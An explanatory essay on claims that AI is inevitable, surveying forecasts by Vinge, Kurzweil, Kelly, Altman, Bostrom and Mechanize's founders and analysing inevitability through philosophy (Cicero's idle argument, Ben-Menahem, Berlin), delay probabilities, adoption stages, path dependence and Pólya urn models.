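# What it means to call AI inevitable

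## Who says AI is inevitable, and what they say will happen

People who call artificial intelligence (AI) inevitable claim that it will arrive, or spread, or transform work and society, whatever anyone now decides about it. Company founders, investors, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have made versions of this claim since at least 1983. Critics answer that no technology is inevitable, because people choose what to build and how to use it. The dispute matters in practice because, if a technology will come regardless, a law against it can change only when or where it arrives.

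Most of the argument today concerns AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Its developers train it on data, adjusting the parameters until it performs well, rather than writing its rules by hand.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate whole jobs, made one of the plainest statements of the claim in *The future of AI is already written* (6 October 2025). They assert that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least "to a first approximation", and attribute this to hard physical constraints and inescapable economic incentives. Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, they write, "regardless of what choices we make now". They think people may be able to delay a technology or regulate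 its use, but cannot forgo it altogether if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI agents, meaning systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, to replace people in virtually every job. They use cleaning as an example. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in every room, while a thousand robots that work without help can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly all work, so tools that only assist workers will lose out in the long run. They give no date. Their argument relies on cases in which several people independently made the same invention, and on the advantage that adopters gain over rivals. They also respond to human cloning and nuclear power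 as possible counterexamples. They think full automation is desirable, and finish by inviting software engineers to join their company and "accelerate the inevitable".

### Vinge and Kurzweil

The claim long predates current AI. In January 1983 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, wrote in the magazine *Omni*, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." The article is the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s earliest citation for "singularity" in Vinge's sense, a point after which the world passes beyond human understanding. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini identify it as the first published statement that such a singularity is bound to come. They note that Vinge was surer of the event than of the technical process that would produce it.

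Vinge gave a fuller argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The four routes he listed were computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that they make their users superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because a country that outlawed it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

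Vinge meant the "if" in that sentence seriously. He considered the possibility that machines cannot think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued. He also mentioned a minority of researchers who suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Then the singularity might never come, and improvements in hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Vinge returned to the question in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 1993 he also allowed that people have some influence over how the singularity happens, comparing it to an avalanche that small things can set off and perhaps direct.

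The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and claimed to have found a law. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the observation that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress accelerates. In his simple model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself (dW/dt = kW), which is exponential growth. He then adds spending on computing, which has also grown exponentially. With that included, the growth rate itself increases exponentially.

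Kurzweil fitted this to 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a given sum would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He accepted the usual objection that exponential growth always runs into a limit, but only for any single method. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But engineers had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and he expected another method to take over whenever the current one reached its limit. Extending the curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the raw computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

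Kurzweil conceded that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and he proposed to create the software by scanning the human brain and copying its design. He predicted that this would lead to his version of the Singularity, "a rupture in the fabric of human history", which he later placed in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini report that he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

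### Kelly and Altman

Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, put the word on the cover of his book *The Inevitable* (2016), but he meant something milder by it. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not," he says in Smithsonian Magazine's interview *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*. In a passage quoted in RANE's *The Future According to Kevin Kelly* (2017), he rejects a stronger version of inevitability, in which history could be rewound and rerun many times and every run would end with teenagers tweeting every five minutes in 2016. Like the founders of Mechanize, Kelly uses the image of water in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of a single raindrop but the general direction is downward. Unlike them, he concludes that people should accept the direction and then choose the specifics, where they have "a lot of choice".

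The investment firm a16z, presenting a podcast with Kelly about the book, counted at least twelve inevitable forces. Sharing was one, but the particular form it took, such as renting out homes on Airbnb, was not predictable. The advice to listeners was to "accept the inevitable", then plan for it and civilise it.

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his statements have probably reached more people than any of these. The central prediction of his short essay "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, was that superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, might come in a few thousand days. He expressed doubt only about the date, writing that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there" (quoted in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*). If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000,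 he was pointing to some time between early 2030 and mid-2038. Fisher and Severini report that he used a stronger word in 2021, calling the future that exponential progress would bring "unstoppable".

His later posts mix certainty with conditions. In February 2025 Altman (2025) listed electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet as products of human progress, "and soon AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Altman calls the term weakly defined and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, in many fields, as well as a person can. His larger forecasts in that post depend on three trends continuing: models improve predictably as companies spend more on them, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and each further gain in intelligence is worth far more than the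 last. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started".

### Certain or merely likely

Fisher and Severini use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and they sort them by how sure they are. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain. Fisher and Severini put Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman in this group, along with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Weak transformationalists think the change is likely. The main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 named two conditions for a radical transformation of humanity. Current trends in technological development would have to continue, and superintelligence would have to be feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions would probably hold, but nobody could guarantee either in advance.

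Vinge's position looks less absolute than the label "strong" suggests. He leaves feasibility open, as Bostrom does, but unlike Bostrom he is sure that the research will not stop, because competition will keep people at it. Kurzweil treats both feasibility and continued research as settled, since he believes that exponential growth is a property of evolution itself.

Bostrom rejected this kind of extrapolation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he relied on surveys of experts and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt that this approach is entirely independent of Kurzweil and Vinge. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and only 31% of the people approached in the more recent survey replied, so people who already took the idea seriously may have been over-represented.

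They trace the remaining disagreement to three questions that they think no scientific proof can answer. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it there. The second is how long a period of history a forecaster can sensibly extrapolate from. The third is whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to further progress. If they do, growth accelerates towards something like Kurzweil's Singularity. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if obstacles multiply faster, technology stagnates.

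The sceptics Fisher and Severini describe include the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distrusted long-range forecasts of this kind, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve for endless growth. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits objects to the idea of inevitability itself. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits 2024) calls it the latest version of technological determinism, a family of views that hold that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. People made similar arguments about the printing press and the car.

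### Five different predictions

People who call AI inevitable disagree about what will happen. They make at least five different predictions, and a person can accept one and reject another.

The most modest claim is that research will continue. Vinge argues this when he discusses governments and laws, and it would hold even if the research never succeeded. A second claim is that somebody will build AGI or superintelligence, as Altman and Kurzweil expect. We can infer little from that about who will use it, but people who advise companies and universities usually mean that AI will be used. Eisikovits describes warnings from consultants and promoters that firms that do not adopt AI will fall behind, students who cannot work with it will not find jobs, and countries without AI weapons will be at a disadvantage to China and Russia. In September 2025, Altman made a friendlier prediction, about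 what people will want rather than what will happen to them if they refuse: "Almost everyone will want more AI working on their behalf."

Automation of all jobs is a much larger claim, and confident forecasters disagree about it. Barnett and colleagues expect human labour to become obsolete. Altman said in the 2024 essay that most jobs would change more slowly than people think and that he had no fear of running out of things to do. In June 2025 he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he expected people to find new ones, as they did after the industrial revolution.

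The last prediction is that a particular company or product will win. None of these writers makes it openly, and Kelly effectively denies it in his remark about the iPhone. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that company leaders imply something close to it. He compared "The Intelligence Age" with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published in October 2024. He thinks both men present AGI as the next stage of history and their own firms as indispensable to it, without mentioning competitors or revenue. Amodei names Anthropic only twice. This is one scholar's interpretation of two texts, and he does not claim to know whether readers took them that way.

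## A definition of inevitability and the four things it leaves to be stated

An event is inevitable at a given time if it happens in every future still open at that time. A future is open if people could still reach it through some combination of their remaining choices and some possible outcome of chance and natural events. If the event doesn't happen in at least one open future, it is avoidable, however likely it is.

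To test a claim that something is inevitable, we need to know four things that "AI is inevitable" leaves out: what will happen, by when, from what starting date, and what the speaker holds fixed while everything else may vary.

Let F(t, H) be the set of futures open at time t in which a list of conditions, H, holds. An event E is inevitable by a deadline T if E happens by T in every future in F(t, H). A looser description of E or a later deadline lets more futures count as successes, while a later starting date or a longer list of conditions leaves fewer futures to check. A speaker can therefore make a doubtful claim easier to defend by describing the event more vaguely, postponing the deadline, waiting a while or assuming more, but the listener then learns less from it. In the extreme case, where H includes every choice that people go on to make and every accident that happens to them, everything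 that ever happened was inevitable.

### Changing one detail at a time

Even sunrise, which looks like the safest case, is inevitable only given a place, a deadline, a starting date and some conditions held fixed. At midnight in Nairobi, sunrise is inevitable by seven in the morning. The same claim is false in Tromsø, in the far north of Norway, at Christmas, because the Sun stays below the horizon there for weeks. It is also false in Nairobi if the deadline is one in the morning. If the starting date is five billion years ago, before the Earth existed, some of the futures open then may have contained no Earth. The ordinary claim also assumes that nothing large enough to destroy the planet arrives overnight. People leave this condition out because it doesn't depend on what they decide.

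A person's death within the next two hundred years is inevitable if human biology stays roughly as it is, but few people's deaths are inevitable by next Tuesday. The starting date matters too, since a death by poisoning may be unavoidable an hour after the victim drinks the poison, even though it was easy to prevent the day before. Inevitability also depends on what the speaker holds fixed. In 1930, a bacterial infection of the heart valves almost always killed the patient, but death was inevitable only given the medicine available before antibiotics.

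How the speaker describes the death matters most. In *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by H. Rackham, 1942), Cicero compared "Scipio will die" with the statement that Scipio will die by violence, at night, in his bedroom. He thought the second was no less true beforehand than the first, and no less inevitable, meaning that a true statement about the future cannot later turn out false, whatever it is about. On the definition used here, Scipio's death was inevitable because he was mortal and so died in every future open to him, but for most of his life his violent death was not, because there were futures in which he died of a fever. Cicero himself warned against confusing the truth of a prediction with necessity, and wrote that people who say a true prediction cannot become false are only explaining what the words mean.

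People who believe in technological inevitability often cite the telephone. On 14 February 1876, as Barnett and colleagues recount, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for it. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor intends to seek a patent, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Somebody who knew about both designs that morning could reasonably have said that a telephone was inevitable within a few years. They would have been wrong to say the same of Bell's patent, or of a working telephone by the end of the month, since Bell did not transmit intelligible speech until 10 March. The claim is also much harder to defend starting from 1800, before anyone had built an electromagnet or a commercial telegraph. And it assumes that inventors could get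 patents and that telegraph companies would pay for better ways to use their wires. Kelly says that telephones were inevitable and the iPhone was not, and he can consistently believe both because the two claims differ only in how they describe the technology.

The Mechanize essay gives a loose description (roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order), sets no deadline and starts from the present. It holds fixed the laws of physics and "unavoidable economic incentives". Treating incentives as fixed is a large assumption, because people can partly choose them. Governments change incentives whenever they tax one thing, subsidise another or make a company pay for the damage it does.

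### Determined, probable, predictable, irreversible

People sometimes confuse inevitability with several related ideas. One is physical determinism, the view that the laws of physics and the present state of the world settle everything that will ever happen, including every human decision. If this view is true, a tossed coin that lands heads had to land heads. But a slightly harder flick would have given tails, and nothing prevented a harder flick except that the person did not choose it. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter on whether science could have developed differently, applies this to history. Asking whether we were bound to end up where we are means asking whether all or most of the possible paths lead to the same place, and that question makes sense whether or not the world is deterministic.

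High probability is also weaker than inevitability. In a lottery where players pick six numbers from 49, a ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning the jackpot. It will almost certainly lose, but there is an open future in which it wins. The distinction seems pedantic for lotteries but less so when the improbable event is a choice. It is very unlikely that every government will agree next year to stop companies from training larger AI models, but they are able to. A forecaster can reasonably ignore that future, but somebody advising those governments cannot, because the advice is about what they should choose.

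Predictability concerns what people know. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses the example of a traveller to show that the distant future is sometimes easier to forecast than the near one. Her position an hour into her journey is hard to guess, but anyone can predict that she will have arrived after five hours. She could still turn round, though, so her arrival is predictable but avoidable. By contrast, a large earthquake on an active fault is inevitable sooner or later, but nobody can predict when it will happen.

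An irreversible event is one that nobody can undo. The extinction of the dodo was irreversible, but sailors and settlers could have avoided it. A sunrise is inevitable but not irreversible, since the sun sets again. People who discuss AI sometimes argue that nobody could withdraw a technology once it has spread. Even if they are right, its spread may have been avoidable.

The last of these confusions is probably the most common. A group can stop many outcomes that no one person could. Voters together decide a national election, even though a single vote almost never changes the result. If everyone else is withdrawing their money from a bank, one depositor can't save it by leaving money in, but the bank would survive if most depositors did. The collapse is inevitable for the single depositor only if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed. People easily forget this condition, and the collapse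 then seems inevitable for all the depositors together.

### Necessity as a matter of degree

Nobody can list every future that was open in 1876, or every future open now, so historians need a definition that requires less information. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed one in which an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. An outcome was contingent if a slightly different starting point would have led to a very different result, and close to necessary if a wide range of starting points would have led to much the same result. Her later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats the two as degrees of stability.

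A ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands, while the lightest touch can send a ball balanced on a ridge down either side. Both movements have physical causes, so causation is not what distinguishes them. Ben-Menahem counts it as a merit of her proposal that it separates necessity from causality, and contingency from chance. It also allows a historian to speak of tendencies without supposing that history has a purpose, whereas Kurzweil goes from a trend in computing to humanity's "destiny". Like the bowl, the valley that Kelly and the founders of Mechanize both describe is an image of low sensitivity.

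An outcome can be insensitive to small changes and still be sensitive to large ones. Whether Gray's lawyer got up early may well have made little difference to the arrival of the telephone, but a long war or a government monopoly that refused to license it might have made a large one. So a technology can be nearly necessary in Ben-Menahem's sense and still be avoidable by the definition at the start of this section, if people are able to act together on a large enough scale. Evidence that small accidents do not matter therefore does not settle whether a deliberate worldwide decision would.

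Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, objected to the idea of historical necessity in *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture that Oxford University Press published in 1954. He delivered it under the title "History as an Alibi", according to a bibliography of his work hosted by Wolfson College, Oxford. He argued that if events could not have gone otherwise, people do not really choose how to act, and it makes no sense to praise or blame them. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* quotes Ben-Menahem's view that Berlin was trying "to create space for contingency and free human action".

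Berlin also objected to people using the idea of inevitability to shift responsibility from themselves to impersonal forces. Deutscher (1955), reviewing the lecture as a Marxist historian and so as a member of a school Berlin was attacking, thought Berlin was fully justified in denouncing those who use inevitability as a "moral alibi". Deutscher also singled out "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted", a saying by the American judge Louis Brandeis that Berlin had quoted.

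The second objection can hold even if the first fails. Many philosophers reject the first because they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their choices have causes that go back before their birth. The second does not depend on any view about free will. A person who helps bring something about and then calls it inevitable has usually treated their own contribution as fixed, along with everyone else's. Ben-Menahem's approach is useful because it sets the free-will problem aside and still allows human action to make a difference. A historian can ask how much the outcome would have changed if certain people had acted otherwise, without first deciding whether they were free to do so.

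### The idle argument

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. The best-known argument for it is ancient, and Cicero says philosophers named it the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would live a life of complete inaction. It concerns a sick person deciding whether to send for a doctor:

- If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
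- If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- One or the other is fated.
- So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It is no stronger or weaker if it starts from the premise that "You will recover" has been true from all eternity. Philosophers still write about the argument. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) compares it with a notorious argument that Richard Taylor published in 1962, which attracted more critics but has a much shorter history.

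Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate but rejected the idle argument. Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (translated by John C. Rolfe, 1927) reports that he defined fate as an eternal and unalterable chain of consequences, yet held that people control their plans and decisions. According to Cicero, Chrysippus answered the idle argument by dividing events into two classes. Some are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Others are complex, because they include other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Recovery from an illness may also be complex, with the doctor's visit as fated as the cure. Rackham translates Chrysippus's term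 for such linked events as "condestinate".

The mistake is in the first two premises. If it is true that you will recover, then you recover in the future that actually happens, and you may see a doctor in that future too. It doesn't follow that you would recover if you stayed at home and called nobody, and in that case you might die.

Carneades, a sceptical philosopher of the next century, was not satisfied with this reply. He argued that if everything has antecedent causes, all events are closely interconnected and happen by necessity, and then nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Cicero thought no argument could be tighter. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that a later version, by the Aristotelian commentator Alexander, also succeeds against the Stoics. Even if these critics are right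 that fate would take the decision to call the doctor out of the patient's power, the idle argument still fails, because they have not shown that the doctor would make no difference.

The development of a technology is clearly complex in Chrysippus's sense, because it depends on what people do. Every invention needs an inventor, and large AI models also need investors, chip factories, power stations and customers. So the claim that technology will come "regardless of what choices we make now" cannot be true if "we" means everybody and "choices" means any choices at all, because there would be no AI if everyone chose not to build it.

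A more sensible reading is that somebody builds the technology in every combination of choices we have reason to take seriously. Oedipus needed Laius in particular, but a technology may have many possible builders, any of whom would be enough. The essay partly supports this reading, because it opens with a choice facing one company. The founders say their only real choice is to hasten the revolution themselves or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". There "we" means a start-up, and the statement is plausible, but a few lines later "we" means humanity. The evidence that one firm's refusal would change little assumes that everyone else behaves as before, so it doesn't show that a refusal by all firms and all states would change little.

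The paper also presents technology as a tree of dependencies, in which nobody can make a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. Cicero reports an old distinction between things without which an event cannot happen and things that make it happen. Lenses are the first kind. We can infer a good deal from the tree about the order in which technologies can appear, but not that each one must appear when its turn comes. The paper relies on incentives for that further claim, and incentives act through people's decisions. Its position is therefore a prediction about what people will choose, although it is worded as if choice were not involved.

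This also explains how Barnett and colleagues can invite engineers to "accelerate the inevitable" without contradicting themselves. They think the arrival is settled but the date is not, so they have a reason to hire people, which a strict fatalist would not.

### The arithmetic of delay

The founders of Mechanize deny that delay can ever amount to prevention. Whether they are right is partly a question of arithmetic. Call the probability that something happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet, its annual chance. To find the probability that it happens within some number of years, multiply together the chances that it fails to happen in each year and subtract the result from one:

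1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 64% chance of happening within 20 years, because the probability that it hasn't happened by then is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The table gives this case and three others.

| Annual chance | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Limit with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 64% | 92% | over 99% | 100% |
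| 2.5% every year | 40% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth smaller each year | 36% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% in year 1, half of that in year 2, a third of it in year 3, and so on | 17% | 20% | 23% | 100% |

The first two rows give the case for inevitability. Stopping a technology for good means stopping it every year, because its builders need to succeed only once. If their annual chance of success is halved, the technology becomes more likely than not to have arrived by year 28 instead of year 14, and the probability still climbs towards 100%. Those fourteen years may be worth a great deal to the people who live through them, but on these figures a law that halves the annual chance would only delay the technology.

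In the third row, the annual chance starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year. It never reaches zero, but the total probability never passes about 40%, even with unlimited time. The total approaches 100% only if the sum of the annual chances grows without limit, and in this row the sum never exceeds 0.5. In the fourth row the sum does grow without limit, so the event will happen eventually, but after a million years the total probability has only just passed one half.

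"It will happen eventually" follows if the annual chance always stays above some fixed level, however low. People who say that somebody, somewhere, might always try have usually shown only that the chance is above zero every year, which is not enough, because the chance could fall so fast that the event may never happen. It might fall because a substitute removes the demand, because the people with the necessary skills retire, or because a prohibition becomes a habit that few want to break. It might also rise, as components get cheaper and more people become able to do the work. We can't tell which is happening from arithmetic, and the record of technologies that people have held back is better evidence.

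The table also assumes that the event is possible. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that AGI is feasible, and gives it a 5% chance of being built each year if it is. The probability of AGI within 20 years drops from 64% to 51%, and with unlimited time it can never exceed 80%. If 20 years pass without AGI, the forecaster should also raise the probability that it is impossible from 20% to about 41%, because a wait that long is more likely if AGI is impossible. Vinge allowed for a similar doubt when he wrote "if the technological Singularity can happen".

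### A carefully conditional claim

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture may be the most careful version of the idea that technologies eventually arrive. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

This is conditional inevitability, which holds only while a stated condition does. Bostrom also states most of the four details. The event is obtaining capabilities, such as flight or fast long-distance communication, and the conjecture does not cover any particular machine. There is no deadline, since he is writing about the long run. He assumes that research in general continues. He does not extend the claim to the path that history takes. He writes that in a rerun of human history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at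 another time and place, or there might have been only a slow trickle of inventions.

He argues that governments and funders can neglect one line of research, but if the rest of science continues, better instruments and understanding make the neglected work easier. Eventually a tiny effort is enough, or someone reaches the same capability by another route. If he is right, the annual chance of a neglected technology tends to rise, and the third row of the table is a poor description of a ban that covers one narrow field and leaves the neighbouring ones alone. This seems a good argument about bans on a single technique. It is weaker for a technology that takes a huge and visible effort at every stage, and people may not make even the tiny effort if they have stopped wanting the result.

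Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to achieve that even an indefinitely long effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop some technology and never do so, even though research continued. One could also accept the conjecture but doubt its condition, because research might effectively stop before the work is complete. Extinction or the repeated collapse of civilisation, both of which he lists among humanity's possible futures, could cause this.

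A reader who accepts both the conjecture and its condition still knows little about what life will be like afterwards. Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, on individual choices and on chance. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

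## The difference between widely adopted and unavoidable

Bostrom's conjecture extends only to the point where someone could build a technology. Several stages separate that point from the point where the world cannot manage without it, and people use the word "technology" for all of them. The table lists six stages, each with a case that reached it. None of these cases except the fertiliser went further.

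| Stage | What has to be true | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | No law of nature prevents it | A crewed landing on Mars |
| Demonstrated | Somebody has made it work | A crewed landing on the Moon |
| Sold | Customers can buy it | Concorde, the supersonic airliner, of which 14 entered airline service |
| Widely used | Most people who could use it do | Microwave ovens, which most American homes have and any of them could do without |
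| Hard for one person to refuse | Refusing costs a lot while everyone else carries on | Driving on the left in Sweden, until 1967 |
| Hard for a society to give up | Even a joint decision to stop would be very costly | Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which helps to feed nearly half the world's people |

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country moved to the right at five in the morning. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters had chosen to keep left, but Parliament decided on the change anyway and spent four years preparing for it. A driver who switched sides alone would have met oncoming traffic head-on, but all drivers could switch together, just as depositors can stop a bank run together but not individually.

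Jointly giving up synthetic fertiliser would be far more painful, because billions of people eat food grown with it. But people came to depend on it only after adopting it. In 1900, before the chemist Fritz Haber had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, farmers fed about 1.6 billion people without synthetic fertiliser. The larger harvests it produced then allowed the population to grow. How hard a technology is to abandon today is therefore weak evidence of whether people could have declined it at the start.

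A product may become widely used for ordinary reasons, which a forecaster should consider before calling its adoption inevitable. It may be useful or cheap, or a government may have paid for it. People may also want it mainly because others have it, as with the telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one. Economists call this a network effect.

In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten homes in towns in the United States had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few customers. From 1935, the federal government made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers formed to build their own lines, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had power. Farms might have got electricity eventually without this subsidy, but the adoption rate in the early 1950s doesn't show whether they would have.

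Nor is wide use permanent. About 42% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1965 and about 11% did in 2023, although cigarettes are addictive.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Wide use of a technology often leads to wider use, because each new user makes it cheaper, better or more valuable for the next. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) worked out the consequences for imagined technologies that compete for the same users and improve as people adopt them. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, sets out a simple version with numbers.

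Half the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B. Before anybody has adopted either, each person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1 for everybody. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each adopts whichever technology gives them the higher payoff at that moment.

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. If A gets 21 ahead, those extra adoptions are worth 2.1 to someone who prefers B, which is more than their 2-point preference for it, so they take A as well. From then on everybody takes A. The same happens in B's favour if B gets 21 ahead. With probability one, one side eventually gets a lead of 21, and on average this takes 441 arrivals.

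Before the first arrival, each technology has an even chance of winning. Once A is ten ahead, its chance is 74%, and once it is 21 ahead, its victory is certain. So whether A's victory is inevitable depends on when it is assessed, even though the quality of A and B has not changed.

Use can also make a technology less attractive. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the same work, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. If two competing technologies both become less attractive with use, adopters who care little about the difference choose whichever is behind, and the two end up with roughly equal shares whatever order people arrived in. Arthur describes history in such cases as "the deliverer of the inevitable" in a passage of the 1989 article reproduced in Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence,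 Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009).

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on early, often accidental, steps. A technology is locked in when switching away from it costs so much that almost nobody does, even if an alternative would have served just as well.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a good example of both wide adoption and unavoidability. The British engineer George Stephenson kept the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert reports that engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, because new lines have to connect with old ones and a railway almost never replaces all its track and wheels at once.

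### Drawing balls from an urn

Probabilists study the same kind of process with a simpler model, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

After two draws the urn holds four balls, and one, two or three of them are red. To get three red balls, you must draw red twice, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of drawing blue twice is also 1/3. That leaves 1/3 for one draw of each colour, so all three results are equally likely.

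This holds for any number of draws, and Mailler (2023) gives a short proof in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*. Any particular sequence of n draws with r reds and b blues has probability r! × b! / (n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours, where r! means r × (r − 1) × … × 1. There are n! / (r! × b!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly r reds is 1/(n + 1), which does not depend on r. After 99 draws, for example, each number of reds from 0 to 99 has a probability of 1%.

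Red's share of the balls still settles down. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With probability one, the share approaches some fixed value, and every value between 0% and 100% was equally likely at the start. Red has a 10% chance of finishing with between 45% and 55% of the balls, and the same chance of finishing with less than 10%. Someone who saw only the end of the process, with red steady at 83%, might look for whatever made 83% red's natural share, but nothing in the process favored that value.

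The final share becomes inevitable if we change the rule and return each ball with one of the *other* colour. Red's share then tends to one half every time. A 1968 theorem, which Mailler explains, implies that this would happen even if the urn began with a million red balls and one blue.

We can also make the feedback stronger. In the ordinary urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share of the balls. Suppose the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of red is then 4/5 rather than 2/3. With ninety red and ten blue, it is 98.8% rather than 90%. One colour's share now approaches 100%, and the other colour eventually stops being drawn. There is a 54% chance that every later draw repeats the colour of the first.

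Before anybody has drawn a ball, it is therefore certain, with probability one, that one colour will take nearly everything, but the probability that it will be red is one half. Kelly's view of telephones and the iPhone has the same form.

### What the models take for granted

The urn example doesn't show whether people had to start drawing, and Arthur's model has the same limit. In the 1983 version, adopters replace worn-out machines and cannot wait or go without, so each has to choose A or B. One of the two must then win if use keeps making a machine more attractive. But people who say that AI is inevitable usually mean that nobody can choose "neither", and the model assumes this without proving it.

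Arthur also showed that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the benefits of extra use eventually level off.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to another assumption, that adopters do not look ahead and nobody promotes either technology. Puffert explains their objection with a second set of numbers from Arthur. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten people who adopt it, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each person in turn chooses A because its payoff is higher at the time. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if those people had chosen B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if B had an owner, the owner could sell it below cost at first, build up its users and recover the money later.

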